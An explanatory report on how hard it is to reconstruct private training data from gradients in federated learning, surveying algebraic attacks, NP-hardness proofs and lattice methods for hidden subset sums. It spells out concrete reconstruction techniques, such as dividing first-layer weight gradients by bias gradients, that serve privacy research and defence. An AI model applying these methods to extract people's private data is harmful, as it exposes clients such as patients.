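# How hard is it to reconstruct training data from gradients in federated learning?

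## Federated learning, gradients and three meanings of "hard"

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties, called clients, keep to themselves. The clients may be millions of phones or half a dozen hospitals. Each client computes how the model should change to fit its own data and sends only that correction to a central server, which merges the corrections into an improved model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) proposed the name and counted privacy among the method's advantages, since photographs and typed messages stay with the client.

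The corrections depend on the data, though, and gradient inversion is the attempt to reconstruct the data from them. It works almost perfectly in some experiments and not at all in others, and researchers disagree about why. Some of the disagreement is factual, but much of it arises because "hard" has three different meanings in this literature, which take a little algebra to tell apart.

### One round of training

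A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose outcome depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training runs an example through the network, condenses the error into a single number by means of a formula called the loss function, and then computes the gradient: a list with one entry per weight, showing how that weight should change to make the loss smaller. (Strictly, the gradient points towards a larger loss and training steps the opposite way.)

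At the start of each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current weights. Under the simplest protocol, FedSGD, each of these clients computes the average gradient over its examples and returns it. The server averages these gradients in proportion to how many examples each client holds, subtracts a small multiple of the result from the weights, and starts the next round.

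FedSGD needs many rounds, and phones have slow connections. Under federated averaging (FedAvg), a client therefore takes many training steps locally before sending the total change in its weights. In one test by McMahan and colleagues, two models each took 240 steps (20 passes over 600 examples, in batches of 50) before the averaging. Overall, FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It also changes the attacker's position, because a FedSGD client returns a gradient computed at weights the server knows, while a FedAvg client that takes 240 steps returns the sum of 240 gradients, 239 of them computed at weights the server never saw. The algebra below is exact only for FedSGD.

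McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim follows from a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the data, but the second is an expectation, and their footnote gives an exception. If a model represents a text as a list of the words that occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

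### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

The attacker in most of this work is the server itself. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) defines a passive server, which other papers call honest-but-curious. It may store and analyse each client's update separately, but it may not alter the network's architecture or send out weights that differ from the model it is really training. An active server makes these changes so that the data is easier to extract. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) catalogues methods for doing so, such as sending different models to different clients and inserting extra components into the network. Geiping and colleagues regard the attack as near-trivial once the server has such freedom. The question of how hard reconstruction is therefore mainly concerns the passive server, since an active one can make the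 problem easy.

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, Wang, Lee and Lei (2023) define the attacker's task as recovering a batch of B examples from the model's weights, the loss function and one gradient averaged over the batch. The attacker has only one gradient because the client chooses the batch, and the server cannot request a second gradient on the same examples. Averaging also erases the order of the examples, so the attacker can at best recover the right set of examples in an arbitrary order.

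In the exact version of the problem, the attacker looks for a batch whose gradient equals the observed one. *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this solving the gradient equation. In the approximate version, the gradient only has to be close. The usual attack, gradient matching, starts from a guess and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the observed one. Such attacks can succeed to different degrees. When Geiping and colleagues tried to reconstruct single photographs from the gradients of a large trained image classifier, the attack revealed much of two pictures of a fish but almost nothing usable from a picture of a black swan.

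An example with d input numbers and a label contributes d + 1 unknowns, and the gradient supplies one equation per weight. Wang and colleagues therefore note that reconstructing a batch of B examples requires at least B(d + 1) weights. One of the small digit-recognition networks in the original federated learning experiments has 199,210 weights and takes images of 784 pixels, so by this count its gradient could determine at most 253 images. The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because many of the equations may repeat each other or reduce to 0 = 0.

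### The first layer as a product of two tables

If the network's first layer is fully connected, each of its neurons takes in every number in the input x. Neuron m multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias to get t, and passes on ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A small change to the weight on the third input number, for example, changes t in proportion to that number, and changes the loss by the change in t times the loss's sensitivity to t. The same holds for the neuron's other weights, so on a single example, the gradient for neuron m's weights is the example itself multiplied by one number, the loss's sensitivity to t.

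Write D_mj for that number: the sensitivity of the loss on example j to the input t of neuron m. Averaging over the batch gives, for neuron m,

(D_m1 x₁ + D_m2 x₂ + … + D_mB x_B) / B

Stack these rows, one per neuron, and the whole first-layer gradient becomes

G = DX / B

X is the data matrix, with one row per example, and D is the sensitivity matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per example. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) prove this as a theorem in *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*. They also split D into a matrix of derivatives and a matrix of zeros and ones that records which neurons each example switched on. Wherever t is negative, ReLU outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so D has a zero there.

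Changing the bias shifts t by the same amount, whatever the example contains, so the bias gradient of neuron m is the same sum without the data, (D_m1 + … + D_mB) / B.

Geiping and colleagues remark that image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer. G = DX/B still holds for any fully connected layer further on, but X then contains the outputs of the earlier layers, and the attacker still has to reconstruct the images from those outputs.

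### One example, then two

When the batch contains one example, reconstruction can be as simple as division. Suppose a neuron has a bias gradient of 0.5 and a weight gradient of (1, −0.5, 1.5). The bias gradient is the sensitivity, and the weight gradient is the sensitivity times x, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the private example, x = (2, −1, 3), up to rounding error. One neuron is enough, provided the example activates it and its sensitivity is not zero. Geiping and colleagues proved more generally that the gradient uniquely determines the input to a stack of fully connected layers, whatever follows them in the network, as long as each layer has at least one non-zero derivative. If the example activates no neuron in the layer, the gradient is all zeros, as it would be for any other input that activates none.

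Suppose we add a second example, x₂ = (0, 1, 1), and the neuron's sensitivities are 1 for the old example and 3 for the new one. The weight gradient is now (1, 1, 3) and the bias gradient is 2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.5, 0.5, 1.5), which matches neither example because it is a quarter of the old one plus three quarters of the new one.

A second neuron gives a different mixture. With sensitivities 2 and −1, its weight gradient is (2, −1.5, 2.5) and its bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (4, −3, 5). Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the coefficients in all such mixtures sum to one. With two examples, every neuron therefore gives a point on the straight line through them. The attacker can find this line, and may collect hundreds of points on it, without learning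 which two points on the line are the training examples.

If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the sum for that neuron has a single term and the division is exact again. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, start from such neurons, subtract each recovered example's contribution from the gradient, and look for neurons that only one of the remaining examples activates.

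### The ambiguity

The trouble with two examples is general, and it comes from a fact about matrix products. For any invertible B × B matrix Q,

DX = (DQ)(Q⁻¹X)

If D and X produce the observed gradient, so do DQ and Q⁻¹X. The bias gradient narrows the choice a little by forcing each row of Q⁻¹ to sum to one. Here is the example above beside one such alternative, where the rows of Q⁻¹ are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5).

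| | True batch | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | (2, −1, 3) and (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 2, 0) |
| Sensitivities, neuron 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 |
| Sensitivities, neuron 2 | 2 and −1 | 2.5 and −1.5 |
| Weight gradient, neuron 1 | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Weight gradient, neuron 2 | (2, −1.5, 2.5) | (2, −1.5, 2.5) |
| Bias gradients | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |

Q has B² entries and the bias gradient fixes B of them, which leaves B² − B free numbers. With two examples, there are two free numbers, which give the position of each example along the line. With a batch of 100, there are 9,900.

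The same algebra also helps the attacker. *SPEAR* (2024) proves that, when D and X have full rank and the batch is no larger than either the number of neurons or the number of inputs, any factorization of the gradient into two matrices of the right shape differs from the true one by a unique invertible matrix Q. Standard software finds such a factorization immediately, and the rank of the gradient normally reveals the batch size. The attacker then only has to find Q, which is much smaller than the data. A batch of twenty colour photographs at 224 × 224 pixels contains about three million unknown numbers, while its Q contains 400.

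The attacker therefore needs information beyond the product to identify the true pair. Under ReLU, about half the entries of D are zero in a freshly initialised network, and a wrong Q mixes the columns of D and fills those zeros in. (The example above has no zeros, so this clue is missing there.) The attacker also knows the weights, and can run a candidate batch through the network to check whether it produces the sensitivities that the candidate Q implies. Deeper layers add further equations. Prior knowledge also helps, since a blend of two photographs usually does not look like a photograph. The rest of the dispute is about whether these clues suffice and what resources the attacker needs to use them.

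### Three meanings of "hard"

Sometimes several different batches produce exactly the same gradient in every layer. The data are then not identifiable from the gradient, and no amount of computing can determine which batch is the real one without outside information. This happens with the silent layer described above, and with a network that already fits its data perfectly, because every example's gradient is then zero. *R-GAP* (2020) analyzes "twin data", different inputs with the same gradient, and Pan and colleagues describe a condition on ReLU networks under which, they argue, infinitely many other batches share the victim's gradient.

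The problem can also be hard because only one batch fits the gradient but finding it takes too long. Complexity theory makes this sense precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An algorithm that takes B² or B⁹ steps qualifies, but one that takes 2^B steps does not. The class NP consists of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Gradient inversion is roughly of this kind, since a computer can calculate the proposed batch's gradient and compare it with the one observed. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

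NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but nearly all instances may still be easy. Wang and colleagues state that inverting the gradient of even a single example is NP-complete in general. As shown earlier, though, one division does this for networks that begin with a fully connected layer. Both can be true because the hard instances must involve other networks or cases where the relevant derivatives are zero. *SPEAR++* (2025) provides a second example. Finding Q from the zeros in D is a form of dictionary learning, which is NP-hard, but polynomial-time algorithms for it succeed with high probability.

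Worst-case hardness is not enough for privacy, because it guarantees only that some batch is hard to reconstruct, and a client wants its own batch to be safe. The fitting notion is average-case hardness, which means that no efficient algorithm solves more than a negligible share of randomly drawn instances. Cryptographers build on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, in this average sense, on the outputs of random inputs. Whether any exist is an open question. Their existence would prove that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, but the reverse implication is unknown. The definition also fits privacy imperfectly, because inverting a one-way function means finding any input that gives the right output, so a different batch with the same gradient would count as a success. An attacker who wants one patient's scan needs the real one, so gradients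 can be easy to invert in the cryptographer's sense while the data remain safe.

In the last, everyday sense, reconstruction is hard if the attacks people have tried fail or need too much computation. Such a finding covers only those attacks, so a better one can overturn it. Before *SPEAR*, researchers assumed that a passive server could exactly recover only batches of one example. *SPEAR* recovered batches of up to about 25 in around a minute each. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report recovering 94 to 100 per cent of ImageNet batches of up to 128 photographs, also with a passive server, from a network that starts with a fully connected ReLU layer.

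A failed attack does not by itself show which kind of hardness stopped it. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, test for this by moving in small steps from a blank starting guess to the true image, which the tester knows. At each step they check whether moving towards the true image improves the match with the gradient more than random moves of the same size do. If it does not, the problem is probably the information in the gradient, and a better search algorithm would not help.

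Researchers hold three views, each based on a different meaning of "hard". Li and colleagues argue that inversion takes too much computing time. They recast it as the hidden subset sum problem from cryptography and estimate that the computation grows like B⁹, so large batches protect the data. Wang and colleagues argue that the structure of the network makes inversion computationally easy, and give a polynomial-time algorithm for sufficiently wide networks. The SPEAR attacks and the work of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also support this view. The third view is that the limit is the information in the gradients. Pan and colleagues argue this for ReLU networks in which the examples of a batch activate the same neurons. Valadi and colleagues reach a related conclusion from experiments. They judge reconstruction by gradient matching improbable for modern image models under a passive server,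 even from a single image. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, likewise find the threat to practical systems limited. These groups have mostly studied different networks. The computations of Li and of Wang start from fully connected layers, where G = DX/B applies directly to the data, while Valadi and colleagues tested the convolutional and transformer models now used for images.

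## The case for hardness: NP-hardness proofs for inverting neural networks

The view that gradient inversion takes too much computing time draws on theorems about a related problem, in which someone knows a network's weights and output and looks for an input that produces that output. Most of the later theorems build on one proved in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies generative models, which turn a short list of numbers into an image, and aims to recover the list from the image, for example to remove noise. The proof does not depend on that use, so the input could just as well be a patient's record.

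### A logic puzzle as a network

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, is to set a number of true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition, or clause, offers three alternatives and holds if at least one of them does. Here is a small puzzle with four variables and three clauses:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

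3SAT is one of the classic NP-complete problems.

Inputs of 1 and −1 represent true and false, and the network has one hidden ReLU neuron per clause. The neuron's weights are −1 for variables that appear plainly in the clause, 1 for variables that appear with "not", and 0 for the rest. Its bias is −2. Each of the clause's three alternatives adds 1 to the neuron's weighted sum if it fails and −1 if it holds. If all three fail, the sum is 3 and the neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. If at least one holds, the sum is at most 1, so the ReLU's input is at most −1 and the neuron outputs 0. The table shows this for two settings of (a, b, c, d).

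| Clause | Weights on a, b, c, d | t for (1, 1, −1, −1) | Output | t for (1, 1, −1, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b or not c | −1, −1, 1, 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| not a or c or d | 1, 0, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| not b or not c or not d | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last layer adds up the three outputs, so the network's output is the number of clauses that fail. The output is 1 for the first setting and 0 for the second, which satisfies every clause. Anyone who can find an input with output 0 can therefore solve 3SAT. With four variables there are only 16 inputs to try, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰.

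Knowing that a solution exists doesn't make the attacker's problem easier. The attacker knows this because the output came from a real input, whereas a 3SAT formula may have no solution. But suppose an algorithm found a solution within n³ steps whenever one existed. We could run it on any formula for n³ steps and check its result against the clauses. If the check failed, the formula would have no solution, so we would have a fast method for 3SAT.

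The proof depends on restricting inputs to 1 and −1. If the input may contain any real numbers, an input of all zeros gives every neuron t = −2, so the output is 0 whatever the formula. Lei and colleagues remove the restriction with a four-layer network. Its first two layers replace any input number above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. The rest of the network has two outputs, one from the clause neurons as before and one that adds up the absolute values of the n resulting numbers. The target is (0, n). Since no absolute value exceeds 1, the sum can reach n only if every resulting number is exactly 1 or −1, and then the first output is 0 only if every clause holds. Deciding whether any real input to a four-layer ReLU network produces a given output is therefore also NP-complete.

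### Approximate answers and exponential time

These two theorems concern only exact answers, but attackers rarely need every pixel to be exact. *MixCon* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) deals with approximate answers. A phone runs the first few layers of a network and sends the result, the hidden representation, to a cloud server that runs the remaining layers. The server has the representation and all the weights, and each input number lies between −1 and 1. The paper proves that, even with two layers, there is a constant ε for which no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an input whose representation matches the observed one to within an average error of ε, unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using random choices, with no false "yes" answers and at most a 50% chance of missing a true "yes". Few researchers expect RP to equal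 NP.

The proof in *MixCon* relies on the hardness of approximating 3SAT. A random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only when all three of its alternatives do. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that doing noticeably better is NP-hard, even for formulas that have a perfect solution. Luca Trevisan extended this, assuming RP ≠ NP, to formulas in which no variable occurs in more than B clauses. Besides the clause neurons, the network's output contains 100B² copies of the absolute value of each input number, all with a target of 1. An input that comes close to the target on all of these must consist mostly of numbers near 1 or −1. Rounding them gives an assignment that beats seven eighths by more than an efficient algorithm could achieve under Trevisan's theorem.

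The theorem's constant tolerance is 1/(60B), and the last step of the proof requires B to be at least ten million, so the tolerance is at most about two parts in a billion, in a network with 10¹⁶ output neurons for every input number. A reconstructed photograph with an error of one per cent would still seriously violate the client's privacy, and the theorem does not show that finding one is hard.

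The experiments in the same paper use quite different networks, small image classifiers trained with an extra penalty that pushes the representations of different classes together. The attack is ordinary gradient descent. On handwritten digits, the similarity of the reconstructions to the originals fell from 0.64 to 0.14 (1 is a perfect match), while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.6 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, similarity fell only from 0.76 to 0.61. These results show that one attack became less effective, which is hardness in the everyday sense, but they are not evidence for the theorem.

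In *Roulette*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2023) reuse the proof for a server that tries to infer the true class of a client's data. They reach the same conclusion for a server that has the device's weights but does not know how its data are distributed. If the server also knows the distribution, they concede, it can easily find the class by running sample inputs through the network and comparing the results. The problem is still NP-hard in that case, but the server no longer has to solve it.

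NP-hardness also does not rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial but still usable, such as one that runs in 2^√n steps. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) rules these out under a stronger assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis is that as clauses get longer, no algorithm for such puzzles does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The proof uses the network above, with the bias changed from −2 to −(k − 1) to handle clauses with k alternatives. It follows that, for any fixed ε above zero, no algorithm can always decide in 2^((1−ε)n) steps whether an input with the given output exists. Two layers are enough for this result with binary inputs, and four with real inputs.

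They also prove lower bounds for approximate inversion, which depend on how the distance between two outputs is measured. For Euclidean distance, they show that it takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c, assuming the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3SAT takes exponential time. If the inputs are binary, this holds even for a single-layer network.

The n in these bounds is the number of values in the input. For a scan with thousands of pixels, no computer could try all 2ⁿ possibilities. For a record of 20 yes-or-no answers, there are about a million, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. The theorem would still hold for such records, but it would not protect them.

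### Networks that compute ciphers

Everything so far concerns the worst case, and a client needs hardness for typical data. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, supply the missing step for outputs, in a lemma on the way to their main theorem about image reconstruction. A ReLU network of polynomial size can carry out any computation that a logic circuit of polynomial size can. The proof builds each kind of gate from one or two neurons, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

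- "y₁ and y₂" is ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1)
- "y₁ or y₂" is ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − y₁ − y₂))
- "not y" is ReLU(1 − y)

Efficient circuits can compute one-way functions, so ReLU networks can too. If one-way functions exist, then for some ReLU network of moderate size, no efficient algorithm can invert the output on a random binary input, except with negligible probability. Gupta and colleagues add that constant-depth circuits can compute many candidate one-way functions, so the network need not be deep.

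This theorem is the strongest one for the defender because it covers nearly every input, but it applies only to a very specific network that essentially implements a cipher.

| Result | Network | Data | Assumption | What the attacker sees besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, exact | 2 layers | each value 1 or −1 | P ≠ NP | one output number |
| Lei and colleagues, exact | 4 layers | real numbers | P ≠ NP | two output numbers |
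| *MixCon*, approximate | 2 layers | between −1 and 1 | RP ≠ NP | hidden representation |
| Duman Keles and Hegde, exact | 2 or 4 layers | binary or real | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | output |
| Duman Keles and Hegde, approximate (Euclidean) | 1 or 5 layers | binary or real | Exponential Time Hypothesis | output |
| Gupta and colleagues, average case | polynomial size | random binary | one-way functions exist | output |

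### Why the theorems do not carry over to gradients

The last column never contains a gradient. In federated learning, the server receives the gradient, which has one number for every weight, rather than the network's output on the client's data. The gradient is usually far more useful for reconstructing that data.

If the client's example in the small 3SAT network is (1, 1, −1, −1), it violates the second clause. The neuron for that clause is then active, so dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient returns the example. This would be just as quick for a formula with a million variables. It also works on the cipher network if some first-layer neuron is active and has a non-zero sensitivity. A network can therefore be as hard as we like to invert from its output and still reveal the input through its gradient.

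The theorems come closer to the attacker's real problem when a network begins with convolutional layers, because dividing gradients then recovers only a hidden representation. *MixCon* studies how hard it is to recover the image from that representation, but a federated server also has the gradients of all the layers in between. Extra information can make a hard problem easy, so the theorem does not settle this case either.

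The literature sometimes confuses the two problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, July 2026), a survey, states that gradient inversion in general "can be NP-hard" but gives no proof. It cites the work on gradients by Geiping and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, and a paper by Lei and colleagues about inverting generators from their outputs, which does not deal with gradients. The survey also lists the generator paper among works that reconstruct data from gradients, so this looks like a mix-up. The claim is still true, and a small change to the 3SAT network proves it.

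### A 3SAT network with a hard gradient

The argument in this subsection is this report's own derivation from Lei and colleagues' two-layer network, not a published theorem.

The construction keeps the clause neurons and the output f(z), which counts the clauses that the input z violates, and gives the output neuron a bias that is currently 0. The client holds a single binary example with a target of −1, and the loss is half the squared error, (f(z) + 1)²/2. Since f(z) is a count and so never negative, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, f(z) + 1, is always at least 1. With a target that the network could output, the gradient could vanish simply because the network already fits its data.

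The gradient then has these entries:

- for the weights of a clause neuron, (f(z) + 1) times z if z violates the clause, and zero if it does not
- for the neuron's bias, and for the output weight attached to it, f(z) + 1 if z violates the clause, and zero if it does not
- for the output bias, f(z) + 1 in every case

Now suppose the server receives a gradient that is 1 at the output bias and 0 everywhere else (18 zeros and a 1 in the small network). No clause neuron can have been active, so the client's example satisfies the formula. Conversely, every assignment that satisfies the formula produces this gradient, so the binary examples that fit the gradient are exactly the formula's solutions.

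Anyone can write down the network and this gradient from the formula without solving it. An efficient algorithm that always found a binary example consistent with a given gradient would therefore solve 3SAT, so the task is NP-hard even for a single example. The server can check a candidate by computing its gradient, so deciding whether a consistent example exists is NP-complete. Whether the server knows the target makes no difference, because the 1 at the output bias rules out a perfect fit, and once all the clause neurons are silent, the target can only be −1. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' statement that inverting the gradient of one example is NP-complete in general.

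Real-valued data need more care, because the all-zeros input silences every clause neuron and fits the gradient without solving the puzzle. A fix suggested by the four-layer theorem is to squeeze the input numbers into the range from −1 to 1 before they reach the clause neurons, and to add one more neuron beside the clause neurons, with t = n − ½ − (the sum of the n absolute values). This neuron is silent only if the absolute values add up to at least n − ½, which forces each of them to be at least ½. The signs of the numbers then give an assignment. A clause that fails gives its neuron a t of at least ½, and a clause that holds gives it at most −½. So the neurons in this layer are all silent only if the assignment solves the puzzle, and the problem stays NP-hard for real numbers with a few extra layers.

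These hardness results protect clients less than they seem to. If a network begins with a fully connected layer with biases, dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients fails to recover a single example only when the layer's entire gradient is zero, so the layer learns nothing from the example. In the 3SAT network, the client contributes almost nothing to training, only a small change to one bias.

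An example also rarely silences a whole layer by chance. If a layer of 200 neurons has random symmetric weights and zero biases, an example activates each neuron with probability one half, so the chance that it silences all of them is about one in 10⁶⁰. Trained networks can behave differently, and later layers can also go silent. The server, not the client, normally decides which network to train, and a server that wants the data has no reason to build a 3SAT problem into the network.

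### Identifiable but not computable

The construction is more useful as an illustration of how data can be identifiable and still out of an attacker's reach.

The small formula has ten solutions, since each of its three clauses rules out two of the 16 assignments and no assignment violates two clauses. If the client's example is one of the ten, the other nine give the same gradient. A server could list all ten and still not be able to determine which is the client's, so the data are not identifiable.

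A 3SAT formula can also have exactly one solution. With three variables, seven different clauses are enough, because each rules out one of the eight assignments. The gradient then fits a single binary example, so the data are identifiable. A server with unlimited time would recover them with certainty, but a server with limited time still has to find the formula's one solution.

Satisfiability almost certainly remains hard even for formulas with exactly one solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in the 1980s that if a polynomial-time algorithm could solve these formulas, even if it failed on all others, RP would equal NP. Their proof adds random conditions to a formula, each of which eliminates about half of the remaining solutions. With reasonable probability, exactly one solution remains at some stage. The assumed algorithm then finds it, and it also solves the original formula.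 So unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can always recover the client's example from the network and gradient, even when they determine it completely.

When only one example fits the gradient, though, computational hardness protects the data only until someone finds a better algorithm or makes a good guess. A hospital's server with a list of 500 possible patients could compute the gradient for each record and see which one matches. The match would be conclusive because no other example fits the gradient.

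### Ordinary networks

Lei and colleagues also give good reasons not to generalize too far from the networks they prove hard to invert. Exact inversion of a single layer is easy, because each positive output gives an equation for the input, each zero output gives an inequality, and linear programming solves such systems efficiently. With more layers this method can fail, because one layer may have many solutions and there is no quick way to tell which of them the previous layer could have produced.

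However, inversion is no longer hard if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. About half of the neurons in each layer are active, which gives more equations than unknowns, so each layer has only one solution and the attacker can work backwards through a network of any depth. The probability of failure decreases exponentially with the size of the input.

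On random networks with 250 hidden and 600 output neurons, gradient descent, the standard approach, failed completely once the input had 60 numbers or more. A method based on linear programming recovered the input every time up to 109 numbers. Someone who had tried only gradient descent would have concluded that inverting these networks is hard for inputs of 100 numbers.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, offer a second comparison. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that finding them for ReLU classifiers is NP-complete. They acknowledge that they chose networks to suit the proof, however unlikely these are to arise in practice, and that average-case proofs in this area are still very difficult to obtain. Yet attackers routinely find adversarial examples. In Marro and Lombardi's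 tests on small image classifiers, a pool of seven fast heuristic attacks overestimated the smallest change that works by only 2 to 5 per cent on average, compared with exact solutions. Vidal and Ferry similarly note that NP-hard optimisation problems are often manageable in practice, and that the best solvers for one large class of them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

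An NP-hardness proof is therefore weak evidence that the gradients clients actually send are hard to invert. Attackers can exploit many features of ordinary networks, including a single active neuron. The proofs in this section also give no reason to expect large batches to be safer than small ones, since each of their hard instances needs only a single example.

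## The batch as a hidden subset sum: a cost that grows with batch size

The NP-hardness proofs do not involve batch size, but it is one of the few things that are easy to change in a real system. Li and colleagues base their B⁹ estimate, and the claim that large batches protect the data, on the hidden subset sum problem, which cryptographers have attacked since 1999.

### Subset sums, open and hidden

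In the subset sum problem, we get a list of whole numbers and a total, and must find which of the numbers add up to the total. If the numbers are 12, 50 and 200 and the total is 212, the answer is 12 and 200. The problem is NP-complete.

In the hidden subset sum problem, we don't get the list either. We get M totals, each of them the sum of some unknown subset of the same B hidden numbers, and have to find both the numbers and the subsets. The cryptographic version also reduces every total modulo a known number Q, which means keeping only the remainder after division by Q. Let x₁, …, x_B be the hidden numbers, and let a_j be a column of M zeros and ones that records which totals include x_j. The column h of totals is then

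h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + x_B a_B (mod Q)

and the task is to find the x's and the a's, in any order, from h and Q.

This problem comes from an attempt to speed up digital signatures. In 1998 Victor Boyko, Marcus Peinado and Ramarathnam Venkatesan proposed that a device store a table of secret random numbers and make each new random number by adding up a random selection from the table. Anyone who could solve hidden subset sums could reconstruct the table, but the only method known at the time was exhaustive search. *The Hardness of the Hidden Subset Sum Problem and Its Cryptographic Implications* (Nguyen and Stern, 1999) presented an efficient attack that broke the scheme for the small tables that would have made it worth using on a smart card.

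### From a gradient to a hidden subset sum

Multiplying the gradient G = DX/B by B gives DX, which has one row per neuron and one column per pixel. If every entry of the sensitivity matrix D were 0 or 1, each entry of DX would be the sum of one pixel's values over the examples that activate one neuron. Each column would then be a hidden subset sum problem, with the pixel's values as the hidden numbers and the activation patterns as the hidden subsets. All the columns would share the same subsets.

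Li and colleagues make the match exact by scaling decimal inputs to whole numbers and choosing Q large enough that taking remainders modulo Q changes nothing. They also set all the loss derivatives in D to one, which leaves only the zeros and ones for the activations.

That replacement changes the problem much more than the scaling does. The derivatives would all equal one if the loss were the sum of the first layer's outputs, but classifiers aren't trained on that loss. Under an ordinary loss, the derivatives are positive and negative decimals that differ from example to example. Li and colleagues present the binary version as a simplification and argue that it is still challenging.

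### Finding the subsets with lattices

Suppose a batch has two examples, and one pixel has the value 12 in the first and 200 in the second. The first example activates neurons 1 and 3, and the second activates neurons 2 and 3. The server sees the totals h = (12, 200, 212), one per neuron.

The attack now looks for whole-number vectors orthogonal to h, meaning that their entries multiplied by the matching entries of h add up to zero. One is (1, 1, −1), because 12 + 200 − 212 = 0. Another is (50, −3, 0), because 600 − 600 = 0. The first would work for any pixel values, since neuron 3 adds up what neurons 1 and 2 receive separately, while the second works only because the pixels happen to be 12 and 200. The attack relies on the first kind of vector being shorter than the second.

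To see why it holds in general, take any vector u and write u·h for the result of multiplying and adding up. Then

u·h = x₁(u·a₁) + … + x_B(u·a_B) (mod Q)

If u is orthogonal to h, the list p = (u·a₁, …, u·a_B) is orthogonal to the hidden numbers. If u is short, p is short too, because the a's contain only zeros and ones. But if the hidden numbers are random and Q is very large, every non-zero list orthogonal to them is long, typically around Q^(1/B). So if u is short enough, p must be all zeros, which means u is orthogonal to each of the hidden columns.

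The vectors orthogonal to h modulo Q form a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The server can write down a basis immediately, but the vectors in it are very long. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, turns such a basis into one with reasonably short vectors in polynomial time. If Q is large enough, the M − B shortest of them are the relations the server wants. The server then uses LLL again to compute the lattice of vectors orthogonal to all these relations, and this lattice contains the hidden columns.

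In the example, the vectors orthogonal to (1, 1, −1) are those whose third entry is the sum of the other two. The only nonzero ones made up of zeros and ones are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are the two activation patterns. The server can then read the pixel values from h. In a real attack, the server finds the patterns from a few pixels, then uses them to solve linear equations for all the other pixels.

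### Three ways to pick out the binary columns

With a hundred examples, LLL usually returns long combinations of the hidden columns, and the server still has to find the right ones.

Nguyen and Stern use BKZ, a stronger reduction algorithm that processes the basis in blocks. Larger blocks give shorter vectors, but the running time grows exponentially with block size. The hidden columns are among the shortest vectors in the lattice, along with the differences between pairs of them, which are easy to filter out. More than twenty years later, in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Solving the Hidden Subset Sum Problem*, Coron and Gini estimated that the block size must grow almost in proportion to B, so this step takes exponential time. Their implementation of the Nguyen–Stern attack solved a problem with 170 hidden numbers in 447 minutes, but they could not solve larger ones.

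Their alternative uses the fact that 0 and 1 are the only numbers equal to their own squares. Suppose that LLL had returned the basis vectors (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) in the small example. The server looks for multipliers w₁ and w₂ that turn them into a binary vector, which has the entries w₁, w₂ − w₁ and w₂. This gives three equations:

- w₁² = w₁
- (w₂ − w₁)² = w₂ − w₁
- w₂² = w₂

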